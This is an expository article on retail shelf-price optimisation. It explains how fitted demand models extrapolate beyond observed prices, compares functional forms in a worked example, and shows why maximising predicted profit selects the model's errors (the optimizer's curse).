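# Optimising shelf prices against a fitted demand model: extrapolation errors and how to guard against them

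## The price optimiser, its demand model and its sales history

Price optimisation means choosing the prices of goods using a statistical model of demand. An analyst fits a function to a shop's record of past prices and sales, which predicts unit sales at any given price. A computer program then searches for the prices with the highest predicted profit. Price optimisation is part of revenue management, and supermarkets, drugstores and online shops can all use it to set shelf prices.

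The optimiser's characteristic failure is that it often chooses a price the shop has never charged. The prediction at that price depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and there are no sales at nearby prices to check it against.

### From sales records to proposed prices

The function fitted to past sales is the *demand model*, written D(p): the number of units it predicts at price p. The program that does the searching is the *price optimiser*. For a single product with *unit cost* c, which is what the retailer pays for one more unit to sell, the optimiser maximises

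(p − c) · D(p).

The first factor is the margin on each unit and the second is the number of units sold. A higher price raises the margin but reduces sales, and the best price balances the two effects. *Elasticity* is the percentage change in units sold for a one per cent change in price. At an elasticity of −2, a one per cent price rise reduces unit sales by about two per cent. Elasticities for groceries are roughly this size. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, estimated elasticities for 9,415 American food stores, and within a typical chain most stores fell between about −2.2 and −2.8.

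A shop sells many products, though, and the price of one affects the sales of others. Cut the price of one lager and some of its new buyers will have deserted another. These are *cross-price effects*, and they turn the objective into a sum over all M products,

Σ (pₘ − cₘ) · Dₘ(p₁, …, p_M),

in which the demand for each product depends on every price in the list.

Ito and Fujimaki (2016), in *Optimization Beyond Prediction*, describe a pipeline with two stages. In the modelling stage, they regress each product's sales on the prices of all the products and on outside conditions such as the weekday, month and weather. In the optimisation stage, they fix the outside conditions at their forecast values and search over prices. Each product has a short list of K candidate prices, for example the list price and a few discounts, and the manager can add rules, such as a limit on how many products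 are discounted at once. With M products there are K^M possible price lists, too many to try them all. Ito and Fujimaki devised an approximation that found nearly optimal prices for 250 simulated products in six minutes on one processor core. An optimiser like this maximises whatever function it is given, so how well its prices work depends on how closely that function matches customers' behaviour.

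Ito and Fujimaki tried the pipeline on 50 beers from a supermarket in Tokyo, fitting the model to 35 months of sales and optimising prices for the following week. When the model used the prices of all 50 beers to predict the sales of each, it predicted that the optimised prices would raise gross profit by 33.2 per cent, which they called unrealistically high. A sparser model, which used about ten prices per beer, predicted a gain of 19.1 per cent, and they thought that too high as well. After a rough deduction for overestimation, the sparser model's predicted gain was still 8.2 per cent, but the full model's prices might even have lowered profit. All these figures are for *predicted profit*, the profit the model forecasts at given prices. The study doesn't report *realised profit*, which is what a shop earns when it charges those prices.

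### Range, support and extrapolation

The *observed price range* of a product is the interval between the lowest and highest prices charged for it in the data. Ito and Fujimaki stayed inside this range by choosing five candidate prices for each beer, in equal steps from its lowest historical price to its highest.

Keeping each price within its observed range is a sensible precaution, but it still allows price lists unlike any the shop has used. Fifty beers with five candidate prices each make about 10³⁵ possible lists, and the record contains 1,065 daily observations. A list of familiar prices might, for example, discount two rival brands that were never discounted in the same week. Outside conditions matter too, since sales at a price charged only in December are no guide to sales at that price in July. The *support* is the set of combinations of prices and conditions near which the data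 contain observations, and *extrapolation* is prediction outside the support. The support is roughly the same as the observed price range for one product under stable conditions, but not for fifty products.

The demand model can also be wrong inside the support of its data because of *confounding*, where a common cause of price and sales makes their association differ from the effect of price. In *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning*, Gupta and Kamble (2026) construct a case in which managers who know their own stores set nearly optimal prices, and a regression that pools the stores gets the sign of the price effect wrong.

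### What shelf-price histories look like

Retailers usually have sales data at very few prices for each product. Gupta and Kamble examined about a year of transactions from a British online gift shop, whose 3,806 products had sold at an average of 3.79 distinct prices, with a median of four. For products with at least three prices, they tried to predict demand at the third most common price from demand at the two most common. The third price lay outside the interval between the other two for 86 per cent of these products, so even a routine test on withheld data usually required extrapolation. Straight lines fitted to each product separately had nearly twice the error of models that pooled information across products. The shop may have posted fewer distinct prices than the data suggest, since some of the variation could come from order size or customer type.

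Supermarkets change their prices far more often, but the prices keep returning to the same level. Eichenbaum, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2008), in *Reference Prices and Nominal Rigidities*, studied three years of weekly data from a large American food and drug retailer. They defined an item's reference price as its most common price within a quarter. The weekly price changed with a probability of 0.41, or about once every two and a half weeks. Yet it equalled the reference price in 62 per cent of weeks, and the reference price itself lasted about 3.7 quarters. Almost a third of all price changes were returns to the reference price. At Dominick's, a grocery chain in the American Midwest, the weekly price equalled the reference price in 77 per cent of weeks. Elberg (2012), in *Reference Prices and Costs in the Cross-Section*, found the same pattern among Chilean retailers, where posted prices changed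 every five weeks on average and reference prices every 29 weeks.

A hundred weeks of sales history at the American retailer would typically contain two or three reference prices, plus temporary departures from them. Eichenbaum and colleagues found that prices rarely changed unless costs did, and that the markup stayed within twenty per cent of its average in over 95 per cent of observations. A retailer who prices like this learns a lot about demand near its usual markup but almost nothing about demand elsewhere. If the usual markup is a poor one, the sales history may not contain a good price.

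Most departures from a product's usual price are promotions. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, studied 47,355 products in 17,184 stores and separated the base price, which changes infrequently, from temporary discounts. The median product went on promotion about once every 6.8 weeks, at 19.5 per cent off. Promotion frequency varied widely across products, from once every 91 weeks near one end of the distribution to once every 2.7 weeks near the other.

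Promotions widen the observed price range, but mostly downwards, and evaluating a price increase requires sales data at higher prices. Some of this data exists, since a quarter of the non-reference prices in the data of Eichenbaum and colleagues were above the reference price. A temporary discount also differs from a lower everyday price. Hitsch and colleagues found that sales roughly tripled during a promotion, whereas an elasticity of −2.5 implies that a 19.5 per cent discount should raise unit sales by only about 70 per cent. The comparison is crude, since the elasticities come from a different study and a different set of products, but the gap is large. One plausible reason is that shoppers stock up during the offer and buy less afterwards. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that this could make the response to a lasting price change smaller than the weekly response. A demand model that treats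 the promotional peak as the response to a permanent price cut will overestimate how sensitive customers are to price.

Comparing stores within a chain adds little price variation to the sales history, because the stores mostly change their prices together. If a hundred stores all move from 1.49 to 1.59 in the same week, the chain has many observations but only two prices. Of the 73 American chains that DellaVigna and Gentzkow examined, 59 had an average correlation of weekly prices between stores above 0.7 and an average price gap below about five per cent. Their demand estimates imply that a store with an elasticity of −2.2 should charge about 17 per cent more than one with −2.8, but the actual difference within chains was 0.4 per cent. Hitsch and colleagues found that the probability of a promotion in one store also rises almost one for one with the share of the chain's other local stores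 that are promoting the product. Prices of the same product differ a good deal across the country, but for the median product the chain accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in average price between stores, so a retailer that fits its model to its own sales has data on little of that variation.

Economists disagree about whether this uniformity is a mistake. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that it costs the median chain 16 million dollars of profit a year, and they suspect managerial inertia. Hitsch and colleagues are less critical. They imitated the demand analysis of a sophisticated retailer and found that, for the median brand, only 7.5 per cent of the store-level elasticities differed detectably from the chain's local average, which leaves managers little basis for tailoring prices to individual stores. This argument may be partly circular, since nearly identical prices are one thing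 that makes such differences hard to detect. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, show that uniformity also varies from product to product within food categories, so an analyst should check the products at hand before assuming it.

Finally, the recorded prices are not always prices that anyone paid. In the kind of scanner data that academic researchers use, the price is weekly revenue divided by weekly units. If a shop cuts a price on Wednesday and the data week runs from Sunday to Saturday, the recorded price is an average of the old and new prices, which looks like an extra price point. Weeks in which a product did not sell have no recorded price, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out that such weeks are more likely when the price is high. The data therefore underrepresent the weeks that would show how badly a product sells at a high price.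 A retailer with its own daily records of posted prices can avoid both problems.

### A running example

Take a product with a unit cost of 1.00. A shop has sold it for 100 weeks at prices spread evenly between 1.40 and 1.60, an average of 1.50. The true demand, which the retailer does not know, is

D = 300 − 100p

units a week. Actual sales scatter around this line with a residual standard deviation of 15 units, meaning that a typical week lands about 15 units above or below it. The scatter has nothing to do with the price, so the example is free of confounding.

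Profit is (p − 1)(300 − 100p), which multiplies out to −100p² + 400p − 300 and peaks at p = 2.00. The table gives values at several prices, including the *regret*, which is the realised profit the shop loses by charging that price instead of the best one.

| Price | Expected units a week | Expected profit a week | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (lowest price charged) | 160 | 64 | 36 |
| 1.50 (average price charged) | 150 | 75 | 25 |
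| 1.60 (highest price charged) | 140 | 84 | 16 |
| 2.00 (best price) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2.40 | 60 | 84 | 16 |
| 2.50 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At 1.50 the elasticity is −1. A small price rise barely changes the takings, and the shop saves the cost of the units it no longer sells, so the current price is too low. At 2.00 the elasticity is −2, because each extra penny loses the same number of units as before, but that loss is a larger percentage of the lower sales.

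The prices in this history cover their range evenly, which makes it more favourable for fitting than most real histories. An actual shop would have spent most of its hundred weeks at two or three prices. But the range is so narrow that expected sales fall by only 20 units across it, not much more than the scatter of a single week. Gupta and Kamble note that, in general, closely spaced prices carry little information about the slope of demand. For a straight line fitted to a given number of weeks, halving the spread of the prices doubles the standard error of the slope.

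The best price is 0.40 above the highest price the shop has ever charged, so leaving the observed range is sometimes right. A retailer who never did so could earn at most 84 a week from this product and would give up 16 a week for as long as demand stayed the same. Any price between 1.60 and 2.40 would earn more than the best price in the record, which is 1.60. Above 2.40 the shop would earn less than it did at 1.60, and above 2.50 it would earn less than it does now.

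## How fitted demand curves behave beyond the observed prices

A retailer fitting a demand model to the hundred weeks of sales in the running example has to choose a *functional form*, the shape assumed for the demand curve. The choice barely affects predictions between 1.40 and 1.60, but above 1.60 it determines how quickly predicted sales fall, and therefore which price the optimiser proposes.

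The optimiser stops at the same condition whatever the form. Profit peaks where the extra margin from a small price rise just offsets the profit on the lost sales:

D(p) + (p − c) · D′(p) = 0,

where D′(p) is the slope of the demand curve. Write e(p) for the size of the elasticity at price p, without its minus sign. The condition then becomes

e(p) = p / (p − c).

With a unit cost of 1.00, the right-hand side is 3 at a price of 1.50, 2 at 2.00 and 1.67 at 2.50, and it stays above 1 however high the price goes. While e(p) is below this threshold, the model predicts that raising the price will increase profit. In the example, e(p) is 1 at the average price of 1.50, so the optimiser raises the price until the predicted elasticity reaches the threshold. The price at which this happens depends on how the elasticity changes with price, which differs between functional forms.

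### Linear, exponential and double-log curves

A linear demand curve, D = a − bp, reaches zero at the price a/b, which economists call the choke price. Its elasticity grows without limit as the price approaches that point, so the optimiser always finds a finite optimal price, halfway between the unit cost and the choke price. In the example, the choke price is 3.00 and the proposed price is 2.00. Predicted and realised profit match, at 100, only because the example assumes that true demand is linear.

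Above the choke price, a linear model predicts negative sales. For a single product this does no harm, since negative sales at a positive margin lower the predicted profit. With several products, however, a linear model can predict profit that has no maximum. Suppose it predicts that each of two lagers loses 100 units when its own price rises by 1.00 and gains 100 units when the other's does. Raising both prices by the same amount then leaves predicted sales unchanged, so predicted profit keeps rising with price. Noisy estimates of cross-price effects can produce this pattern even when true demand does not have it.

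The exponential or *semi-log* form comes from regressing the logarithm of sales on price. It gives D = A·exp(−βp), so that each extra penny removes the same percentage of the remaining sales. The elasticity is βp, which grows in proportion to the price, and the best price is c + 1/β. A curve of this form that matches the example's demand at 1.50 in both level and slope is

D = 150 · exp(−(p − 1.5)/1.5).

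Here 1/β is 1.50, so the optimiser recommends a price of 2.50 and predicts a profit of 115.5. The shop would actually earn 75, the same as it earns today at 1.50.

Logit models, which derive sales from customers' choices among competing products, behave much like the exponential curve when each product has a small market share. Goldszmidt, Henry de Frahan and colleagues note in *Price Elasticities in Logit Demand Models* (2026) that the elasticity in a standard logit model is then close to a linear function of the product's own price. In the mixed logit, a more flexible version in which customers' tastes differ, the elasticity is close to a quadratic function of own price, unless the model allows customers' price sensitivity to be correlated with their tastes for other features. An analyst who uses a more flexible model may therefore still be assuming in advance most of how the elasticity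 changes with price.

The constant-elasticity or *double-log* form comes from regressing the logarithm of sales on the logarithm of price. It is convenient because the fitted coefficient is the elasticity itself. Demand is D = A·p^(−η), the elasticity has size η at every price, and the best price is c · η/(η − 1) if η is greater than 1. With a unit cost of 1.00, that formula gives:

- 2.00 at an elasticity of −2
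- 3.00 at −1.5
- 6.00 at −1.2
- 11.00 at −1.1

At −1 or any weaker elasticity there is no best price. Economists call such demand *inelastic* when the elasticity is weaker than −1.

The double-log curve that matches the example at 1.50 is D = 225/p, with an elasticity of exactly −1. Its predicted profit, 225 · (1 − 1/p), keeps rising with price towards 225. If the retailer caps the price at 3.00, the optimiser selects the cap and predicts a profit of 150, but nobody buys the product at that price. A slightly different elasticity estimate would not fix the problem. With the example's hundred weeks of data, the standard error of the elasticity is about 0.26, so one sample might give −1.2 and a proposed price of 6.00, while another might give −0.8 and no finite price.

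### Trees, neural networks and Gaussian processes

Machine-learning models have no single formula for the demand curve, but they also extrapolate according to a rule. A *regression tree* splits the observed prices into intervals, called leaves, and predicts the average sales of the training weeks in each. Its prediction is constant above the highest split. Boosted trees add many trees together and random forests average them, so their predictions are also constant above the highest split in any of their trees.

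When predicted demand is constant, its elasticity is zero and predicted profit rises linearly with price. If the last leaf in the example covers prices close to 1.60 and predicts 140 units, the model also predicts 140 units at 3.00. That gives a predicted profit of 280, but the shop would earn nothing at that price. Trees also distort the search inside the observed range. Predicted profit rises across each leaf and drops at the next split, so the optimiser tends to propose prices just below a split, wherever the fitting algorithm places it.

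Many neural networks use units whose output is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The fitted demand curve is then made of straight segments, with a single straight line beyond the last kink. The slope of that line is hard to estimate. If the last kink in the example lies at 1.55, and the analyst fits a straight segment on each side by least squares, the slope of the upper segment has a standard error of about 140 units per 1.00 of price, while the true slope is −100. If the fitted segment passes through 140 units at 1.60 with a slope of −50, the optimiser proposes a price of 2.70, which has a predicted profit of 144.5 but earns 51. With a slope of −150, it proposes 1.77, which has a predicted profit of 88 and earns about 95. If the fitted slope is upward, the optimiser proposes the price cap.

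The shape of a neural network's demand curve far beyond the observed prices depends on the network's design. A network whose units level off at high inputs eventually predicts constant demand, as a tree does. A piecewise-linear network trained to predict the logarithm of sales eventually predicts sales that follow an exponential curve. Two networks with equal errors on the training data can also have different final slopes, because their training started from different random values.

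A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown demand curve as a random function in which nearby prices have similar sales. Its prediction starts from the *prior mean*, an average curve that the analyst specifies in advance, and adjusts it towards the data. The adjustment fades with distance from the observed prices, at a rate set by the length scale. If the length scale is 0.20, the price of 3.00 lies seven length scales above the nearest observation, and with a typical similarity function the adjustment there is practically zero.

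Analysts often set the prior mean of a Gaussian process to the average of the training data, which in the example is 150 units. Predicted sales then fall to about 140 at 1.60 and climb back to 150 at higher prices. At 3.00 the predicted profit is 300, even more than the tree predicts. A prior mean of zero instead pulls predicted sales down to zero away from the data, and the proposed price then depends on the length scale. Analysts can also use an ordinary demand curve as the prior mean, so that predictions far from the data follow that curve. A Gaussian process reports a standard deviation that grows away from the data, but an optimiser that maximises predicted profit does not use it.

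### Fit inside the observed range

The table compares four of these models in the running example, with a cap of 3.00 on the price.

| Model | Units predicted at 1.60 | Units predicted at 3.00 | Proposed price | Predicted profit | Realised profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 140.0 | 0 | 2.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponential | 140.3 | 55.2 | 2.50 | 115.5 | 75 |
| Double-log | 140.6 | 75.0 | 3.00 | 150 | 0 |
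| Tree | 140.0 | 140.0 | 3.00 | 280 | 0 |

The three smooth curves agree to within 0.5 per cent between 1.40 and 1.60. At 1.40 they predict 160.0, 160.3 and 160.7 units, differences far smaller than the weekly scatter of 15 units. Each curve would explain about 13 per cent of the variation in sales. If demand followed the double-log curve, fitting a straight line instead would raise the residual standard deviation from 15.000 to 15.001.

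More data from the same prices would hardly help. The curves differ in curvature, which an analyst could test for by adding a squared price term to the linear regression. The shop would need about 23,000 weeks of sales, or more than four centuries, for the difference between the linear and double-log curves to reach two standard errors. If it had charged a wider range of prices, spread evenly from 1.20 to 1.80, about 280 weeks would be enough. Testing the models on withheld weeks wouldn't help either, because those weeks have the same narrow range of prices.

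Real scanner data can be just as inconclusive. *Pricing Decisions Under Demand Uncertainty* (Kalyanam, 1996) compared semi-log and double-log models using store sales of several leading national brands. Plausibility checks, residual analysis, classical statistical tests and predictions on withheld data did not settle which form was right, so the profit-maximising prices remained uncertain too. Bayesian probabilities for the two forms were more conclusive, and favoured the one that predicted better on withheld data. But they did not consistently favour one form across brands and never ruled either out.

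Kalyanam averaged the forms, weighting each by its probability, and chose prices against the mixture. In a simulation, this recovered potential profit gains well. How well it works depends on which forms the analyst includes. In the running example, with an equal mixture of the exponential and double-log curves, the optimiser still chooses the cap of 3.00, where realised profit is zero. With an equal mixture of the linear and double-log curves and the same cap, it chooses a price of about 2.23, and realised profit is about 95. The second mixture does well because it happens to contain the true curve.

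Applied economists use different functional forms for demand. *When Demand Is Estimated with a Misspecified Model* (2008) lists published demand studies by the form they used. Habit and convenience probably explain part of the variation, since an analyst whose data cannot distinguish between the forms has little other basis for choosing one.

The smooth curves agree that the shop should raise its price but disagree about how far. At 1.50 each predicts 150 units and a slope of −100, so each implies that a rise of 0.01 would add about 1.00 to weekly profit. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, show that a model with the wrong form can lead to the right price if the seller keeps collecting data. Their seller charges two nearby prices, fits a straight line, moves to the price that is optimal for that line and repeats the process.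 Under fairly general conditions the price converges to the true optimum even though demand is not linear, because each new fit estimates the slope of demand near the current price. A model with only one adjustable parameter may settle on a wrong price or oscillate. A retailer who fits a model once to old data and then makes a large price change does not get this repeated correction.

### Infinite prices from inelastic estimates

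When estimated demand is inelastic, a double-log model taken literally recommends an infinite price. This matters in practice because retailers often estimate inelastic demand. Montgomery and Bradlow (1999) point out in *Why Analyst Overconfidence About the Functional Form of Demand Models Can Lead to Overpricing* that analysts frequently use logarithmic models and that estimates for whole grocery categories tend to be inelastic.

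Cross-price effects explain how this can be consistent with the elasticities of −2 or stronger that are usual for individual groceries. In *Hierarchical Bayes Models for Micro-Marketing Strategies*, Montgomery studied twelve refrigerated orange juice products in 83 stores of the Dominick's chain. The average own-price elasticity was −2.75, and the average cross-price elasticity was 0.18, meaning that a one per cent rise in one juice's price raised another's sales by 0.18 per cent. If all twelve prices rise by one per cent, each juice loses 2.75 per cent of its sales through its own price and gains about 11 × 0.18, or 1.98 per cent, through the others, a net loss of about 0.8 per cent. Montgomery's measure of the category elasticity, which weights products by market share, averaged −0.85 across stores. Demand was inelastic in three quarters of the stores, and the estimate was slightly positive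 in one.

An optimiser that sets all twelve prices can therefore exploit a weakness in the model that an analyst looking at one juice at a time would miss. It raises all the prices together, and the model predicts that most customers will stay, but the model has no term for shoppers who buy their juice at another shop.

These low elasticities need not be estimation errors. In slides titled *Creating Retail Decision Support Systems using Consumer Transaction Data*, Montgomery (2005) reports an experiment that divided 86 stores among unchanged prices, prices seven per cent lower and prices seven per cent higher. Compared with the stores that kept their prices, the higher-priced stores sold two per cent fewer units and earned 17 per cent more profit, while the lower-priced stores sold three per cent more units and earned 18 per cent less profit. Both changes in volume imply elasticities much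 weaker than −1. The experiment may have been too short to capture shoppers switching stores, but over that small price range the inelastic estimates correctly implied that raising prices would increase profit. It did not test price rises as large as 50 or 100 per cent.

Montgomery and Bradlow argue that extrapolation errors come from inference and not necessarily from the model's specification. Double-log models fit the data well, but optimising with them leads to prices outside the observed range, where analysts trust the predictions as much as those inside it. Montgomery and Bradlow instead let uncertainty about the functional form grow with distance from the observed prices, which gives lower and finite optimal prices even when demand is inelastic.

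Replacing the double-log form with one that always has a finite optimum would help if the analyst knew which form was better, but sales between 1.40 and 1.60 aren't enough to determine that. A finite optimum can also be wrong without looking wrong, whereas an infinite price at least alerts the analyst to a problem. In the running example, the exponential curve has its optimum at 2.50, a price that a manager might accept, but the shop gains nothing by charging it.

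Montgomery and Bradlow also suggest that overconfidence about functional form may partly explain why retail prices are lower than the optimal prices calculated from demand models, a gap that Little and Shapiro discussed in 1980. Another explanation is that retailers charge too little, and Montgomery concluded in his orange juice study that Dominick's was systematically underpricing. The two explanations are compatible, because the seven per cent experiment suggests that modest increases would have raised profits, while the much larger increases calculated from the models depend on the shape of the demand curve.

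### Early constraints on the answer

Before Montgomery and Bradlow proposed their remedy, researchers had mostly dealt with implausible prices in two ways. Some avoided double-log store models and built up store demand from models of household choice. Others, including Reibstein and Gatignon in 1984 and Montgomery in 1997, kept the fitted curve and constrained the optimiser until its prices were reasonable. Palekar, Daruka and Singh, in *Optimal Product Line Pricing*, credit Reibstein and Gatignon with explicitly using cross-elasticities to price each item in a product line.

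Montgomery (1997), in *Creating Micro-Marketing Pricing Strategies Using Supermarket Scanner Data*, looked for prices tailored to individual stores. He held each store's average price and total revenue at their current levels to preserve the store's image. *Competitive and Consumer Responses* gives further reasons for these constraints. Shoppers remember individual prices poorly, and supermarkets compete mainly through their general price levels and promotions, so changes that cancel out within a category should provoke little reaction from customers or rivals. The constraints also prevent the optimiser from raising every price at once, the kind of change for which the model is least reliable.

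The orange juice study shows how much of the predicted gain depended on these limits. It used a semi-log model and limited price changes to ten per cent, the range the retailer had been willing to consider in controlled experiments. Store-specific prices raised predicted gross profit by 3.46 per cent with average price and revenue held constant, and by 29.08 per cent without those two constraints.

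A rough calculation suggests that the bound of ten per cent was still limiting the larger figure. Gross profit on refrigerated juice was about 25 per cent of the price, so a ten per cent price rise increases the margin per unit by 40 per cent. At an elasticity of −0.85, it also loses about eight per cent of sales, so gross profit rises by roughly 29 per cent. If the whole category were one product with exponential demand and a current price of 1, the unit cost would be 0.75 and 1/β would be 1/0.85, so the formula c + 1/β would give a best price of 1.93. Without a bound, the optimiser would nearly double the price of orange juice. The calculation ignores differences between the brands, but it shows that a model with a finite optimum can still give an absurd recommendation.

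Montgomery plotted one store's predicted profit against the prices of its premium and store brands. Profit was highest in a corner of the plot, where premium brands were 20 per cent more expensive and store brands 20 per cent cheaper, so he concluded that the true maximum of the fitted function lay outside the plotted range. He wrote that his model approximated demand only around current prices, and that experimental data supported using it for price changes of about ten per cent but perhaps not for larger ones.

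Constraints of this kind are still normal practice. *A Note on Optimal Product Pricing* (2025) describes an optimiser that uses own-price and cross-price elasticities to choose prices subject to constraints. Constraints limit the damage from a bad extrapolation, but they do not change the fitted curve.

### Shape constraints on the curve

An analyst can instead restrict the shape of the fitted curve. The most common restriction is *monotonicity*, which requires that predicted sales never rise with a product's own price. Several boosted-tree packages offer it as a setting and reject any split that would violate it. Monotonicity rules out some of the worst errors, such as a Gaussian process whose predictions climb back to average sales, a neural network whose last segment slopes upwards, and a positive price effect produced by confounding.

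Monotonicity does not rule out any of the four models in the table, because constant demand is also monotone. If the shop sells 140 units at 1.60, monotonicity implies only that it will sell between 0 and 140 at any higher price. The tree predicts 140, the top of that range, at every higher price.

The other three curves are also the most optimistic that certain assumptions allow. If the analyst knows the exact level and slope of demand at 1.50, then under each assumption in the next table, sales at higher prices can be no greater than one of these curves predicts.

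| Assumption about demand as the price rises | Most optimistic curve | Most units possible at 2.50 | Fewest units possible at 2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales never increase | Tree | 140 | 0 |
| Elasticity never weakens | Double-log | 90 | 0 |
| Percentage of sales lost per penny never shrinks | Exponential | 77 | 0 |
| Number of units lost per penny never shrinks | Linear | 50 | 0 |

Stronger assumptions tighten the upper bound on sales, which limits how far an optimiser can overestimate profit. None of these four assumptions sets a lower bound. Demand could satisfy all of them and still collapse just above 1.60, for example because a neighbouring shop sells the same product for 1.65.

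Under the opposite assumption about curvature, that each extra penny loses no more units than the penny before it, sales can't fall below the straight line that continues the slope at 1.50. The shop would be sure of earning at least 100 a week at a price of 2.00. But a nearby competitor would break this assumption too, and so does the logit curve, which steepens before it flattens. The example's sales data can't confirm the assumption, since that would again require measuring curvature between 1.40 and 1.60.

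Some economists ask what a seller can guarantee under weaker assumptions. Weber (2025), in *Monopoly Pricing with Unknown Demand*, assumes that demand is monotone, among other conditions, and chooses the price that maximises the worst-case ratio of actual to best possible payoff. *Guarantees in price experimentation* considers a firm that knows its demand curve slopes downwards, and also knows limits on the curve's steepness and a minimum level of sales at one price.

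In the running example, the best guaranteed price depends heavily on the steepness limit. Suppose the shop knows that it sells 140 units a week at 1.60 and that sales fall by at most 150 units for each 1.00 increase in price. The price with the highest guaranteed profit is then 1.77, which guarantees 88 a week, compared with 84 at 1.60. If the limit is 200 units, the best guaranteed price is 1.65 and the improvement is only 0.5 a week. If the limit is above about 233 units, raising the price above 1.60 cannot increase the guaranteed profit. The shop has to get the limit from outside the sales history, perhaps from similar products or from stores that have charged more.

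## Why maximising predicted profit selects the model's errors

In the running example, the exponential, double-log and tree models all predicted far more profit at their proposed prices than the shop would have earned there. Choosing the price with the highest predicted profit tends to pick a price where the model is too optimistic, even when the model has the right functional form. Two short inequalities explain why.

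### The error at the chosen price

Write π(p) for the profit the shop would earn on average at price p, and π̂(p) for the profit the model predicts. The model's error at that price is

err(p) = π̂(p) − π(p),

which is positive when the model overestimates. Let p* be the best of the prices that the optimiser is allowed to choose, and p̂ the price it does choose. The optimiser chose p̂ because no allowed price has a higher predicted profit, so

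π̂(p̂) ≥ π̂(p*).

Each predicted profit is the true profit plus the error, which gives

π(p̂) + err(p̂) ≥ π(p*) + err(p*),

and rearranging gives

err(p̂) − err(p*) ≥ π(p*) − π(p̂).

The right-hand side is the regret, the profit lost by not charging the best price. The model's error at the chosen price, measured as predicted minus true profit, therefore exceeds its error at the best price by at least the regret. This holds whatever the functional form, fitting method or data.

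The exponential curve predicts a profit of 115.5 at a price of 2.50, where the shop would earn 75, so its error is 40.5. At 2.00 it predicts 107.5 and the shop would earn 100, so its error is 7.5. The regret from choosing 2.50 instead of 2.00 is 25, the difference between the two actual profits. This equals the difference between the errors, 33, minus the 8 by which predicted profit is higher at 2.50. The other two models have larger errors and larger regrets.

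| Model | Chosen price | Error at chosen price | Error at 2.00 | Difference | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.50 | 40.5 | 7.5 | 33 | 25 |
| Double-log, cap of 3.00 | 3.00 | 150 | 12.5 | 137.5 | 100 |
| Tree, cap of 3.00 | 3.00 | 280 | 40 | 240 | 100 |

An error that is the same at every price doesn't change which price the optimiser chooses. If a model overestimates profit by 20 everywhere, the optimiser still chooses 2.00, although profit will be 20 lower than predicted. Regret comes from differences in the error between prices.

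The inequality also limits the regret, which can't exceed 2δ if the error is at most δ in either direction at every allowed price. Between 1.40 and 1.60 the double-log curve's error in weekly profit is below 0.4, so an optimiser confined to those prices would lose less than 0.8 a week compared with the best price in that range. Once the search extends to 3.00, the error reaches 150 and the limit is useless. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the general problem that optimisation can exploit a model's prediction errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

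The inequality doesn't determine whether the error at the chosen price is positive, so predicting the error's direction requires an assumption about the model. For example, a model that underestimates profit everywhere will also underestimate it at the price the optimiser picks.

### Predictions that are right on average

Suppose the shop's hundred weeks could be repeated many times, with the same prices and the same underlying demand but new random scatter in sales, and the model were refitted each time. The predictions are *unbiased* if, at every fixed price, the predicted profits average out to the true profit. The linear fit's predictions are unbiased in the running example because true demand is a straight line.

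In every one of these histories, the predicted profit at the chosen price is at least the predicted profit at p*. The same must then hold for the averages. Since p* is a fixed price that doesn't depend on the sample, its predicted profit averages out to π(p*). And no allowed price earns more than p*. Writing E for the average over histories,

E[π̂(p̂)] ≥ π(p*) ≥ E[π(p̂)].

On average, predicted profit at the chosen price is at least the highest profit the shop could achieve, and realised profit is at most that. The first bound holds because the expectation of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations. Predictions that are unbiased at each fixed price can still be too high on average at the chosen price, because the scatter that produces the model's errors also determines which price looks best.

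Ito and Fujimaki stated this result for price optimisation in 2016 but left out the proof for lack of space. *Unbiased Objective Estimation in Predictive Optimization* (Ito, Yabe and Fujimaki, 2018) gives the proof and an example in which both choices are equally good. A gambler wins a dollar for calling a coin correctly. She doesn't know the coin is fair, so she tosses it three times and calls whichever side came up more often. If all three tosses agree, she estimates her chance of winning at 1, and otherwise at two thirds. Her estimate averages 0.75, but her true chance is always 0.50. The observed share of heads is an unbiased estimate of the coin's probability, so the excess comes entirely from using the same tosses to choose the call and to value it.

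In the running example, the slope of the linear fit has a standard error of 26 units per 1.00 of price. The next table shows two fits, one with a slope one standard error too shallow and the other one standard error too steep. Both lines pass through the true sales of 150 units at a price of 1.50.

| Fitted slope | Predicted profit at 2.00 | Chosen price | Predicted profit there | Realised profit there |
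|---|---|---|---|---|
| −74 | 113 | 2.26 | 118 | 93 |
| −126 | 87 | 1.85 | 90 | 98 |
| Average | 100 | 2.05 | 104 | 95 |

At the fixed price of 2.00, the two predictions average exactly 100, the true profit. At the chosen prices, they average 104, while realised profit averages 95. A retailer with the steeper line will earn 98, which is 8 more than predicted, but a retailer with the shallower line will earn 25 less than predicted.

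More data shrinks this kind of error. With 400 weeks instead of 100, the standard error of the slope halves to 13. The same calculation then gives an average predicted profit of 101 and an average realised profit of 99. No amount of data at the same prices would remove the exponential curve's error, because it comes from the curve's shape. The curve's predictions are biased, so the second inequality doesn't apply to them, though the first still does. A demand model fitted to real sales will usually have both kinds of error, and their sum affects which price the optimiser chooses.

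### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in the context of decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The *optimizer's curse* is the tendency of that option to turn out worse than its estimate. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder for an oil field is likely to be the one who most overestimated the oil. Some recent work calls both effects the winner's curse.

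Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth exactly zero. An analyst's estimates of their values are independent and unbiased, each with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The expected disappointment grows with each added option, but by less each time. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces with the example in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*.

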